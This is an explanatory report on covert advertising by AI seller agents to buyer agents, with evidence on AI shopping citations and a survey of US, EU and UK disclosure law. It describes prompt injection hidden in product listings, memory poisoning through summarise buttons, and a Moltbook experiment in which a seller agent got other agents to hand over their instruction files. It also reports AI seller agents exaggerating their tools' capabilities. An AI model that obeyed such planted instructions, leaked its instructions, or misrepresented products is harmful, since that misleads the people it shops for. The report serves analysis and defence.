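# Undisclosed advertising by AI agents to other AI agents

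## What is it for one AI agent to advertise to another?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps, such as searching the web, reading pages, sending messages and, if its user allows it, making payments. An agent's principal is the person or firm it acts for. A buyer agent searches for, compares or buys products for a principal, and a seller agent promotes or sells products for a merchant, a brand or some other payer. One agent advertises to another when a seller agent produces text meant to make a buyer agent favour a product. The advertising is undisclosed when the buyer agent gets no sign that anybody paid for it.

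Agents that can buy things reached the general public in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI's Dots can browse, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and have been included in the company's $20-a-month plan since 2 December (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, 2026). According to company figures, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Meta's Muse in its first six weeks, and shopping is its most common use (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

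Sellers also use AI agents. Meta (2026) offers firms a Business Agent that recommends products from the firm's own catalogue and closes sales. WhatsApp Business, a Meta service, says more than a million businesses use one. Meta describes the customers as people, but Osmonbekov describes the company's plan for personal agents to deal directly with businesses' agents instead of clicking through websites built for people.

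### An air fryer under $120

A single purchase can show where money influences the process. A person asks a buyer agent for an air fryer under $120. The agent reads a marketplace listing and a review page, then asks a brand's seller agent some questions.

On the marketplace, a merchant can pay for a higher place in the search results. The marketplace may then attach a sponsored tag, a label showing that someone paid for the placement. A platform endorsement, by contrast, is a badge such as "Overall Pick" that the marketplace itself gives a product. Merchants can also spend money on the wording of their listings. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock marketplace for AI shoppers and found that a seller-side agent could win substantial market share through minor tweaks to product descriptions. No tag marks that kind of spending, and one would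 probably be uninformative, since every merchant tries to write a good description.

The review page earns affiliate fees, which are commissions a retailer pays the publisher when a reader buys through one of the page's links. Even if the reviewers believe everything they write, the commission can affect which fryers they test, which shop the links lead to, and whether the page ever advises a reader to keep the old oven. The page might leave out a fryer whose maker has no affiliate programme, and the buyer agent can't detect that omission by reading the page more carefully.

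The buyer agent asks the brand's seller agent whether the basket is dishwasher-safe and whether the brand has anything under $120. The seller agent answers from the brand's catalogue, so it doesn't mention a rival's $89 model with a bigger basket. The brand may also have told its agent to sell last year's stock first.

Payment can also enter before the buyer agent has read anything. In *Advertising to Agents*, the pseudonymous blogger Cendyne (2025) imagined a phone assistant that recommends a taco place and leaves out a cheaper one with equal ratings. The owner of the recommended place had paid an advertising network, which, unknown to the owner, put the restaurant at the start or end of the assistant's context window, the text a model has in front of it when it answers. Neither the merchant nor the user would think to look there. Cendyne reasoned that search results subsidised by advertisers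 will cost an agent's provider less than results without advertising. The piece is a forecast with an invented example, not evidence that this happens.

The buyer agent's own operator may also have an interest in the sale. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports Meta's claim that Muse contains no advertising. Osmonbekov reports that Meta also plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale, which doesn't necessarily contradict that claim. If every merchant paid the same percentage, the fee would give Meta a reason to want the person to buy a fryer, and a more expensive one, but no reason to prefer one brand to another at the same price. If rates differ, or some merchants don't take part, the fee does give Meta a reason to prefer some fryers to others.

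The person can still approve or refuse the agent's choice at the end. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's Wallet feature completes purchases inside ChatGPT with the user's approval, and Constantin reports that Muse asks before doing anything consequential. But a request for approval typically shows a product and a price. By then the agent has already rejected the other fryers, and the person never saw the sponsored tag, the affiliate notice or the conversation with the brand.

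### Five facts a disclosure could state

"Disclosure" can refer to at least five facts, and a rule that requires one of them may leave the others hidden.

1. The speaker is software. This matters for other reasons, but it gives a buyer agent no information about money. A human clerk answering the brand's chat window would have the same interest in selling the fryer.
2. The speaker acts for a particular principal. For the brand's seller agent that is the brand. For an agent that calls itself a kitchen adviser, the answer could be its readers, its publisher or an appliance maker.
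3. Someone pays the speaker. The payment might be a flat fee for featuring a fryer, or a free fryer to keep.
4. The speaker's pay depends on a sale. A publisher with a flat fee has the money whatever the reader does next. A publisher on commission loses by advising against a purchase, and if one fryer earns 10% and another 3%, it also loses by recommending the wrong one.
5. Somebody bought the speaker's ranking. This fact is about order and not about words: the listing at the top may be accurate in every line. The marketplace sold the position, so the marketplace is the party best placed to state it.

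A sponsorship disclosure, as the term is used here, is a statement that someone paid for a message, ranking or recommendation, and that identifies who paid. It need not include the fact that the speaker is software or, unless a rule requires it, that the pay depends on a sale. The Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for connecting people's agents to companies, already has each side of a conversation state whether a person or an AI is speaking, but its home page doesn't mention paid promotion.

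The form of a disclosure matters as well as its content. A publisher can write "we may earn a commission" in grey type at the foot of a page, or it can make a machine-readable disclosure by putting the same fact in a fixed data field that software can read without interpreting prose.

### Why the brand's own agent hides little

Suppose the review site also runs an agent that answers questions from other agents. The buyer agent asks both this agent and the brand's agent for the best air fryer under $120, and they name the same model in the same words. An appliance maker pays the review site's agent for each sale, but neither agent mentions money.

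The brand's agent has concealed very little. A buyer agent that knows it is talking to the brand can work out that the brand pays for the conversation, wants a sale, and won't volunteer a competitor's strengths. The review site's agent has concealed more, because it hasn't told the buyer agent about the payment that would explain its answer.

US advertising guidance calls the tie between the review site and the appliance maker a material connection, meaning a link between speaker and seller, such as payment, that could change how much weight an audience gives a recommendation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Disclosure of material connections* (2025), an endorser should disclose such a tie clearly and conspicuously when the audience does not reasonably expect it. That condition separates the two agents, because an audience already expects a brand's agent to work for the brand. The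 *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, similarly treats promotion as deceptive if it misleads consumers into thinking it is independent or impartial, because knowing the source typically changes how credible they find it. In its advice to businesses, the FTC calls this common sense, since anyone weighing a glowing recommendation would want to know that the seller had paid for it. The FTC was writing about human audiences, and whether its reasoning also applies to software is a separate question.

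The hidden fee could make recommendations much less informative, even to a buyer agent that weighed evidence perfectly. Suppose there are five suitable fryers, each equally likely to be the best, so any one of them has a 20% chance. An honest reviewer recommends a given fryer with probability 0.8 if it is the best and 0.2 if it isn't. Its recommendation multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, from 1:4 to 1:1, which raises the chance to 50%. A reviewer that recommends whichever fryer's seller pays, regardless of quality, provides no evidence, so the chance stays at 20%. If the buyer agent can't tell which kind of reviewer it has and considers both equally likely, the recommendation has probability 0.9 if the fryer is the best and 0.6 if it isn't. The odds then rise by a factor of only 1.5, and the chance becomes about 27%. A buyer agent that believed every recommendation would therefore overrate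 the paid one, at 50% instead of 20%, and one that allowed for hidden fees would underrate an honest one, at 27% instead of 50%. Honest reviewers would therefore also gain from disclosure, provided that the paid ones complied.

Real agents don't weigh evidence perfectly, and they may trust a source simply because it seems independent. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) cites work in which language-model agents revised their choices when their own confidence was low and their peers appeared highly confident. It also points out that a platform that knew agents trusted their peers over its own suggestions could show them more agent-written reviews to raise the purchase rate. An appliance maker could similarly pay agents to recommend its products to their peers.

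The contrast has limits. Even within its own catalogue, a brand's agent can hide things, such as an instruction to clear old stock. The buyer agent itself looks the most independent of all to the person it serves.

### Four kinds of influence

Undisclosed sponsorship is one of several ways to sway a buyer agent, and people often discuss them together. They call for different remedies.

Open sales talk is persuasion by a speaker whose interest is obvious. The brand's agent calls its fryer quiet, compact and easy to clean, and the buyer agent knows whose agent is talking. Such talk may be useful to the buyer. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites a study of live online shops in which AI assistants on the seller's side raised sales and also reduced returns, which suggests that some customers got products that suited them better. Open sales talk can still have too much influence on an easily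 impressed agent, but the solution is to improve the buyer agent, since a disclosure notice would only repeat what it already knows.

Every statement in an undisclosed sponsorship may be true. The review site's agent recommends a decent fryer but leaves out why it picked this fryer over four others.

False claims are a different problem and can arise without a hidden payer. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up markets in which ten real data-gathering tools competed to be chosen by buyer agents. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description and was told only to get it selected more often. The prompt neither suggested exaggeration nor asked for honesty. With all five AI models tested as sellers, the sellers came to claim data that their tools failed to return for most items. The buyers' success held up with four of the models. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8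 Flash, the sellers copied one another until the descriptions no longer distinguished the tools, and the buyers fell back on choosing by position in the list. The share of questions they got answered in the Amazon market dropped from 89% to about 30%, close to what random choice would give.

A sponsorship disclosure would not have helped those buyers choose, because all ten descriptions came from vendors and would have carried the same label. An air fryer shopper has more to go on than they did, since Tang and colleagues deliberately withheld vendor names and usage counts and kept prices equal. An agent can also disclose its commission and still lie about the basket size, and US guidance treats these two issues separately. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General considerations*, an endorsement may not convey anything that would be deceptive if the advertiser said it directly, while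 the duty to disclose payment is in a different section.

Prompt injection is text placed in material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. A merchant might add a line to the fryer's listing, in white letters on a white background, telling any shopping assistant to choose this model and not mention the others. The line gives the buyer agent no reason to prefer the fryer. It is written to look like a command from someone entitled to give one, and labelling it as sponsored wouldn't make it acceptable. This is a security problem, and the defence is to build agents that don't follow instructions found on product pages. Some text is harder to classify, though. "Assistants shopping on a budget should start with this model" is phrased as advice, but a buyer agent might treat it as advice or as an order depending on how its developer trained it.

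One message can combine several of these. For example, the review site's agent could take a fee for a message that overstates the fryer's capacity and includes a hidden instruction. A duty to disclose sponsorship would address only the fee.

### Two questions

Should an agent have to disclose that someone is paying it to promote a product to another agent? Would the other agent choose differently if it knew?

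A duty to disclose advertising could be worth having even if the buyer agent ignores the disclosure, because the agent could pass it on to its principal before the person approves the purchase, or keep it in a log for an investigator to read later. Conversely, an agent might react strongly to a disclosure and make a worse choice, such as rejecting the best fryer under $120 merely because its maker had paid for a placement. Recognition, which means noticing that a message is advertising, is also different from giving the message less weight. A buyer agent could correctly label the review site's answer as an advertisement and still buy the fryer because of it.

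A duty could also fall on the buyer's side. Cendyne observed that today's agents are not advisers with a legal obligation to act in the user's best interests. Lawmakers could bind whoever provides the buyer agent to a duty of loyalty, which is a legal duty to act in the principal's interest, free of undisclosed conflicts. That duty would apply whether or not the review site's agent disclosed its fee.

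Most of the evidence on the second question comes from experiments with human audiences or with AI agents reading labels on product listings. Researchers have run few direct tests in which one agent tells another, in conversation, that it takes money for its recommendation.

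## Is covert promotion to AI agents already happening?

AI assistants already draw on commercial web pages for most of their shopping answers, and Microsoft has caught dozens of companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. There is much less evidence of one agent promoting products to another. That evidence is mainly one person's informal experiment and studies of a social network for AI agents, where humans can also post through the agents' accounts.

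### Affiliate and brand pages

An assistant asked which payroll software to buy typically searches the web, reads several pages and writes an answer with links to its sources. Some of those pages' publishers earn money from the products they recommend. A person who opens such a page can often find a notice disclosing this, but the assistant's answer shows only a small label with the source's name.

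GetCited, a Berlin agency, measured how common these pages are. As Rijo (2026) explains in *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds*, the agency and its partner DataPulse Research wrote 3,334 English questions covering 748 types of product and service. In April 2026 an analytics company put the questions to ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews (the summaries shown with its search results) and Perplexity, an AI search engine. The researchers then searched the pages the three tools had cited for 22 markers of commercial content, such as affiliate notices and advertising labels. They also counted the shopping sections of some well-known publishers that they had verified by hand.

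Of 106,758 citations, 25.4% led to a page that disclosed a commercial interest. Affiliate notices were the most common disclosure, at 21.4% of citations, while advertising labels appeared on at most 1.8%. 86% of answers cited at least one commercial page.

| Tool | Average sources per answer | Commercial share of citations | Answers citing at least one commercial page | Answers built mostly on commercial pages |
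|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 19 | 22.5% | 91% | 5% |
| Google AI Overviews | 9 | 23.6% | 77% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 10 | 31.1% | 89% | 17% |

The 86% figure mostly reflects how many sources each answer has. If each of ChatGPT's 19 sources had an independent 22.5% chance of being commercial, about 99% of its answers (1 − 0.775¹⁹) would include at least one commercial source. The real figure is a little lower, presumably because commercial pages cluster in certain product categories. The share of answers built mostly on commercial pages, about 11% across the three tools, is a better guide to how much influence those pages could have.

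GetCited makes money by placing comparison articles on media sites to get assistants to recommend its clients, so a high figure helps it sell that service. DataPulse had published the same data under its own name in May, so the two publications don't confirm each other. Counting each page once, however often the tools cited it, lowers the commercial share from 25.4% to 20.5%. Still, the researchers' affiliate detection was right more than 95% of the time on a hand-checked sample. The share could also be too low, because the scan would miss any page with a disclosure that software couldn't detect.

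GetCited identified most of the commercial pages by their disclosure notices, so a publisher that concealed its commissions would usually not have counted as commercial. The results therefore don't show publishers hiding anything. The disclosure is lost later, when the assistant writes its answer. Pachal (2026), in *Sponsored labels in AI answers miss the bigger trust problem*, writes that affiliate disclosures almost never make it into the answer, and that OpenAI's response so far has been to link to the sources. Few people follow such links. Pachal cites Pew tracking in which Google users clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1% of visits.

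Pachal doubts that carrying the disclosures over would help, since nearly every shopping answer would then have one. That is a good objection to labeling every answer that uses even one affiliate page. But if the label were only for answers based mostly on commercial pages, only about one answer in nine would have it, by GetCited's numbers.

Software vendors' own pages disclose less. For their *Self-Promotional Content Data Study*, the marketing firms Minuttia and Convex Works put 18,084 questions about software to six search and AI platforms. Many of the pages the platforms cited were lists of recommended products, and 34% to 47% of those lists came from a vendor that had included its own product. Of these, 87% ranked the vendor's product first and only 16% clearly disclosed the vendor's involvement. The 20 most-cited vendors received just 6% of the citations, so a few big companies don't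 account for the pattern.

A vendor's list partly resembles both the brand's agent and the review site's agent in the air fryer example. The vendor publishes it on its own website, so a careful buyer agent could work out whose list it is. But the list looks like an independent comparison, and an agent could easily take it for one if it didn't check whether the site's owner sells the winning product.

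Other firms report very different counts. MediaPost reports that Muck Rack, which sells public relations software, found that 99% of the links AI tools cite come from non-paid sources. Differing definitions probably explain most of the disagreement. According to beSpacific's *What is AI Reading*, Muck Rack's paid category covers sponsored content, pages with marketing intent and sales pages. The description doesn't mention affiliate reviews, so a news site's product review would presumably count as journalism even if it earned commissions. If so, Muck Rack's 1% for paid sources is close to GetCited's 1.8% for advertising labels, and both firms found that outright advertisements are rare.

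Yext, which sells brand-visibility software, found that 86% of AI search citations come from websites and listings that brands control, according to Russell's *First-party websites, product listings dominate AI search citations*. This matches GetCited's 86% only by coincidence, because GetCited counted answers rather than citations.

Each of these firms found that assistants rely heavily on the kind of source it helps clients to influence. The marketing firm LQ Digital was especially open about this, announcing that 18.7% of the publishers cited in AI search results were "influenceable" through affiliate relationships or content placements, and urging brands to pursue affiliate partnerships. Northwestern University's Spiegel Research Center reached a compatible conclusion from a much smaller sample of 160 queries, finding that affiliate publishers and brands' own content do well in Google's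 AI Overviews for informational searches.

All this research concerns assistants that answer questions. A buyer agent researching a purchase on the open web would probably read many of the same pages, but these studies didn't follow agents through to a purchase.

### Text that only AI visitors receive

*Agentic Branded Content* (2026), a draft specification dated 10 June, describes how publishers can add a brand's text to a page when an AI agent visits, while human visitors get the page unchanged. If a site adopted it, people who clicked on a source to check an assistant's answer would wrongly assume that the assistant had read the same page.

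The process has four steps:

1. A visitor requests a page, and the publisher's server reads the visitor's User-Agent, a line of text in which visiting software identifies itself.
2. If that line names an AI agent, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the server sends the page's address to a provider, which is a company that manages the brands' side of the arrangement.
3. The provider returns a "brand card" to match the page's topic, for example a carmaker's card for a car review. If no brand is eligible, it returns nothing.
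4. The server inserts the card and sends the combined page to the agent.

A card is under 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) long. It contains a brand label, a summary, links and bullet points designed for language models. The sample card promotes a Renault hybrid. Alongside facts such as the engine's power, it includes the judgement that this is the most accessible hybrid city car in its segment.

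The sample card indicates something about its origin, since it starts with the words "Brand · Renault" and its code marks it as complementary to the main article. But an ordinary car review might also have "Brand: Renault" at the top, and the card includes no statement that anyone paid for the insertion, even though the specification describes the cards as sponsored content. Publishers can post a separate file that lists their authorised providers, but it is optional and doesn't name the brands or mention particular payments. An agent that read only the article wouldn't see it.

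The designers of brand cards argue that AI agents read publishers' pages to answer questions and give the publishers nothing in return. They say the cards would earn publishers money from those visits and give the agents relevant, structured information. That may be a fair argument for selling advertising aimed at AI visitors, but it doesn't explain why the cards aren't labeled as paid. Writing "Paid for by Renault" instead of "Brand · Renault" would add only a few words.

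The cards would also weaken the remedy that OpenAI relies on. Someone who followed a citation link would see the article without the card and could not tell that the card had contributed to the answer. An investigator could find the card by requesting the page with an AI agent's User-Agent. A buyer agent that browsed with an ordinary browser's User-Agent would get the version shown to humans.

The specification doesn't name any publisher that serves brand cards. It is at version 0.1, and its designers expect details to change. Adoption wouldn't take much technical work, because the designers have released open-source sample implementations and a publisher could add the cards with a single tag or a small program on its existing servers.

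### Instructions to remember a company

Many assistants save facts about their users, such as a preferred writing style or a current project, and use them in later conversations. If a company could add its own entry to these saved facts, it might influence the assistant's recommendations long after the user had forgotten visiting the company's website.

Microsoft (2026) found companies attempting covert promotion to AI agents through buttons that offer to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking the button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and also to remember the company, often as a trusted source. Microsoft calls the technique AI recommendation poisoning.

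Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. All were real businesses, not hackers or scammers, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples are instructions to treat a website as an authority on some topic, but the most aggressive prompts put whole passages of marketing copy into the assistant's memory. Freely available tools produce the buttons, and their makers advertise them as a way for websites to build a presence in AI memory.

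These are counts of attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed as a result. It did find that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that several previously reported behaviours no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot. Microsoft sells security software, so it benefits if customers worry about such attacks. But the figure of 31 companies is probably an undercount, because the researchers looked only at links in email traffic and many such buttons are on ordinary web pages.

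The button promised only a summary, and nobody told users that they were helping to promote a company. A suspicious user could hover over the button to read the full request, or look through the assistant's saved memories afterwards. The promotion was harder for the assistant to detect, because the instruction arrived as though its own user had written it. These companies were mostly promoting themselves, so they mainly hid that they had written the instruction, rather than any payment.

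In these cases, a person had to click. Microsoft warns that instructions hidden in web pages, documents and emails can also alter an assistant's memory when it processes them. These companies didn't use that method, but it would be more of a concern for buyer agents, which read many pages without anyone watching.

### Agents promoting products to other agents

The best-documented attempt to advertise to agents in conversation took place on Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) reports that the site's homepage at one point listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments. Far fewer agents were writing posts. For *When Agents Talk*, a study of security risks on the site, 10a Labs (2026) collected 228,684 posts from the first two and a half weeks, all written by about 39,500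 accounts.

In *How to Win Friends and Influence Non-People*, Liss describes sending an agent to Moltbook to find out whether advertising works on AIs. The agent, named she-sells-z-shells, first asked other agents what they would like advertised. They suggested security tools, computing resources and new datasets. Liss then made a product called a Horcrux, after the objects in the Harry Potter books that preserve a piece of a wizard's soul, and offered it to agents as a means of self-preservation that humans couldn't interfere with.

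The seller agent promoted the Horcrux under posts about self-preservation. Dozens of agents praised the idea, expressed interest or followed its account, but most did nothing more. The seller had more success after it began telling other agents that responding would prove they had real agency. Some of them then handed over the files that describe their personality and instructions.

Liss doesn't say how many agents were approached, how many files were obtained or how many Horcruxes were sold, and the pitches weren't compared under controlled conditions. Praise is weak evidence of persuasion, because language models often respond warmly to whatever they read. Many of the agents may also have been unable to pay. Handing over a file of instructions is more serious, but it is a security failure and doesn't show that the agent would have bought anything.

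The experiment also didn't test disclosure. The seller agent's name hinted that it had something to sell, but Liss doesn't say whether it told other agents who was behind the product. Before posting the marketing copy, Liss showed it to a second instance of the same agent without revealing who had written it, and that instance dismissed it as sensationalist. An agent may therefore be critical of sales copy when asked to review it, even if agents praise similar copy when they come across it in a discussion thread.

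Larger studies of Moltbook show many attempts at influence, but they don't isolate paid promotion. 10a Labs used a language model to classify posts and labelled 12.88% of them manipulative, meaning that they used covert pressure, false authority or urgency to steer beliefs or behaviour. That category covers much besides selling, and 10a Labs warns that it may include too many posts. Another 1.48% were labelled malicious, a category that includes scams and attempts to steal passwords.

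Some of this activity came from people. Moltbook's design lets humans post through agents' accounts, and 10a Labs found two spam campaigns that did this, reaching about 5,000 posts a minute at their peak. 10a Labs argues that a harmful post poses the same risk whether a human or an agent wrote it. That is reasonable for a buyer agent deciding what to believe, but because humans can post through agents' accounts, it is impossible to tell from Moltbook posts how often agents themselves promote things.

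Some promotion in AI agent communities is open. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they connect otherwise separate parts of the network. The top-ranked account belongs to a culture magazine, and others near the top offer to help agents use a particular connection service or launch their own cryptocurrency tokens. Their profiles make these purposes clear, but another agent couldn't tell from them whether anyone pays the accounts.

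A prominent account may still have limited influence. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites Williams and Ferdinand, who found that almost all active agents became connected within a day but reciprocated far less than people do on Reddit or Bluesky. The agents seemed mainly to broadcast. A seller agent could reach a large audience on Moltbook without having many exchanges.

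### How well established each practice is

Affiliate pages and vendors' own lists are common sources for AI shopping answers. The percentages come from interested parties, but these firms sell competing services and, allowing for their different definitions, all found large amounts of commercial material. Companies do plant instructions in assistants' memories, though the scale and effects of the practice are unknown. Liss's experiment showed that a seller agent can get other agents' attention and occasionally get them to do something unwise. Brand cards are still only a proposal.

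No documented case in any of the four channels matches the air fryer example, in which a review site's agent appears independent but takes a maker's money and recommends its product to a buyer agent in conversation. This is only weak evidence that such cases don't exist, because private conversations between agents are harder to study than the web pages that GetCited loaded or the public posts on Moltbook. Finding a hidden payment would probably require a log of the conversation and the seller's financial records.

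## What does advertising law require sellers to disclose to people?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, a seller that pays for a recommendation generally has to make sure the audience can tell it was paid for. Lawmakers and regulators wrote these rules for human audiences. The rules cover the affiliate commission when a person reads the air fryer review page, and the purchased ranking when a person searches the marketplace directly. They differ in what a regulator has to prove and how much a seller stands to lose.

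### The American test for deception

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which FTC (2016) quotes, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The provision doesn't mention payment or disclosure. The duty to disclose rests on the FTC's interpretation of "deceptive", which the agency published in a 1983 policy statement. ABA's *Deceptive and Unfair Practices*, a handbook from the American Bar Association, gives the three parts of the test:

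1. There is a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers.
2. The FTC judges this from the perspective of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The representation, omission or practice is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers do or decide about a product.

A publisher can deceive readers with a review in which every sentence is true, because an omission can be enough. The FTC doesn't have to find a reader who was misled, since the test is whether the review is likely to mislead. It also doesn't have to prove actual injury, according to a legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA (2025).

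The FTC's Endorsement Guides (16 CFR Part 255) apply this test to recommendations. The Guides interpret Section 5 but don't have the force of law, so the agency still has to show deception under the statute. They define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion of someone other than the advertiser. A paid fryer review can be an endorsement, while the brand's own product page normally isn't.

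The duty to disclose a material connection covers more than cash. The Code of Federal Regulations includes business, family and personal relationships, and the Guides also count free products and the possibility of payment. The endorser has to disclose the connection if a significant minority of the audience wouldn't expect it. A review site would therefore have to disclose its commissions if a significant minority of its readers didn't know about them, even though many readers probably know by now that product reviewers earn commissions.

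Endorsers must disclose enough about the nature of their connection to the seller for consumers to judge how much it matters, but they don't have to give complete details. A reviewer can therefore write that it earns a commission on sales without adding that one fryer maker pays 10% and another 3%, so readers may not know which fryer it has the most financial reason to recommend.

The Guides require disclosures to be "clear and conspicuous", which means difficult to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. A disclosure must take the same form as the endorsement, whether spoken or written. Online disclosures should also be unavoidable. The FTC's *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023), the notice that introduced the current version, describes this as necessary for them to work at all. A disclosure of a commission in grey type at the foot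 of a long page would therefore probably fail this standard. FTC staff also advise against relying on the words "affiliate link", because some readers won't know that they refer to a commission.

Both the endorser and the advertiser can be liable for failing to disclose their connection, and the advertiser can be liable even when the endorser is not. The Guides advise advertisers to tell their endorsers what to disclose, monitor them, and act when endorsers don't comply. Advertising agencies and other intermediaries can also be liable for their part in creating or spreading the endorsement.

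### When a label isn't enough

Disclosure doesn't always make a paid recommendation lawful. In one example in the Guides, a website ranks wireless headphones and manufacturers pay it for higher positions. The FTC considers those rankings deceptive even if the site doesn't claim to be independent. A general notice that manufacturers pay the site wouldn't fix this, because the payments decide the order. If the site takes only affiliate commissions and doesn't let them affect the ranking, a clear disclosure is enough. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a ranking method is also misleading if it puts products higher because their sellers have a relationship with the site.

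Even if the publisher of the fryer review page never sold a position, the ranking would be deceptive on the FTC's view if its editors gradually came to favour the makers with the best commission rates. The standard notice wouldn't excuse it. An outsider would find this hard to prove. The FTC would presumably need to compare commission rates with rankings, or find a message in which somebody explained the choice.

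A separate FTC rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, prohibits a business from falsely presenting a website it controls as a source of independent reviews when the products reviewed include its own. The rule could apply to some of the vendors' lists that Minuttia and Convex Works counted, if those lists led readers to think an outsider had made the comparison. A vendor that openly ranks its own software first on its own website is less likely to violate the rule.

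Advertisers can also mislead through layout. In its 2015 statement on deceptively formatted advertisements, the FTC applied the 1983 test to advertisements that resemble articles, reviews or search results. The agency judges the overall impression, including how closely an advertisement matches the material around it, and an accurate label in an obscure place may not change that impression. If a link looks like a news story but opens an advertisement, a disclosure on the page it opens comes too late, because the reader has already clicked believing it was news.

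### Paid search results in the United States

Search engines openly sell positions in their results. The FTC's staff have never told them to stop, but in 2002, after a complaint from the consumer group Commercial Alert, the staff advised search engines to separate paid results from unpaid ones with clear and conspicuous disclosures. Many companies followed the advice at first, but according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC later came to believe that compliance had declined.

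Engle (2013), writing for the FTC's advertising division, sent out updated guidance. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* lists the recipients as seven general search engines, including Google and Bing, and 17 of the busiest specialised ones for shopping, travel and local business. Engle recommends marking advertisements with a text label and either a more prominent background colour or a border. According to the guidance quoted in eWeek, the label should state explicitly that the result is advertising, be large enough for people to notice, and appear close to that result.

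The staff expected search to change. In a passage quoted in TechRadar's *FTC to search engines*, they mention voice assistants and say paid results should remain distinguishable whatever form search takes. For spoken answers, Engle recommended an audible disclosure at a volume and pace that listeners can follow. If someone asks a phone for an Italian restaurant and it names one that paid for the position, the phone should also disclose the payment aloud. Cendyne's imagined taco recommendation would go against this advice.

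The letters are FTC staff guidance and are not legally binding. A search engine that ignored them would risk an action under Section 5, but the FTC would still have to show that reasonable users were likely to mistake the search engine's advertisements for ordinary results.

### European Union rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 covers dealings between traders and consumers. Under Article 7(2), a trader misleads by omission if it fails to identify the commercial intent of a practice, the intent isn't already apparent from the context, and the omission is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. American law has a similar exception for connections that the audience expects, and a similar materiality requirement. In both the EU and the US, a shop assistant can therefore praise a fryer without disclosing that the shop pays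 them, because customers already understand that.

Annex I of the Directive lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. A regulator doesn't have to show that a listed practice had any effect on consumers' decisions, which makes a case considerably easier to bring. Two of the listed practices involve hidden payment.

Point 11 bans using editorial content in the media to promote a product when a trader has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make this clear. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a non-cash benefit can count as payment if it has a monetary value and a definite link to the promotion. In that case, a clothing retailer had let a fashion magazine use its photographs free of charge to promote a shopping event. A sales commission clearly has a monetary value, so an affiliate review would probably meet that part of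 the test, but the link might be harder to establish if the publisher chose its favourite fryer before joining the affiliate programme.

Point 11a, which the EU added in 2019, requires a trader that answers a consumer's search query to disclose clearly any paid advertisement in the results and any payment made specifically for a higher ranking. Such payment can be indirect, according to the amending directive's introductory text, as when a merchant accepts a higher commission on each sale in return for a better position. An ordinary listing fee that every merchant pays doesn't count. If a marketplace takes 8% from all fryer sellers but gives a higher position to those who agree to pay 12%, the extra four percentage points are payment for ranking, and the marketplace has to disclose that this payment affected the order.

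The Digital Services Act adds duties for online platforms, which are services that store material from their users and show it to the public. Marketplaces and social networks are platforms, while a publisher that only posts its own reviews is not, and small firms are exempt from these duties. Under Article 26(1), a platform must let each user identify, clearly and in real time:

- that an item is an advertisement
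- on whose behalf the platform is showing it
- who paid, if that is a different person or firm
- the main criteria that determined who would see it

Of the American and European rules, this one requires the most information about who is behind a message. If an importer paid to promote another company's fryer, the user should be able to find out both companies' names, but not the amount paid.

Article 26(2) covers promotion that the platform didn't sell. If a brand pays someone to post about a fryer on a social network, that person has no advertising contract with the network, which may not know about the deal. The platform must therefore give users a way to declare that their post contains commercial communication, and must then mark the post for everyone else, so the disclosure depends on the user's honesty.

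### United Kingdom rules

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the British regulations that had implemented the EU's Directive. Its consumer provisions, in force since April 2025, keep the ban on undisclosed paid editorial content and the duty to identify commercial intent where the context doesn't reveal it. The important change is that the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, can now decide without going to court that a firm has broken the law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

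### The rules side by side

| Rule | Who must disclose | What | To whom | In what form | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: Section 5 and the Endorsement Guides | Endorsers and advertisers | A material connection that a significant minority wouldn't expect | The endorsement's audience | Hard to miss and easy to understand; unavoidable online | FTC order or court injunction; civil penalties in some cases |
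| US: 2002 and 2013 staff letters | Search engines | That a result is advertising | People who search | An explicit label next to the result, plus shading or a border | None under the letters; possible action under Section 5 |
| EU: Directive, Article 7(2) | Traders | Commercial intent, unless apparent from context | The average consumer | Clear and timely | National penalties, with fines in coordinated EU cases |
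| EU: Directive, Annex I, point 11 | The trader that paid for editorial content | That it paid | The medium's audience | In the content, or through clear images or sounds | As for Article 7(2) |
| EU: Directive, Annex I, point 11a | Traders that provide search results | Paid advertisements and payment for ranking | Consumers who search | Clear | As for Article 7(2) |
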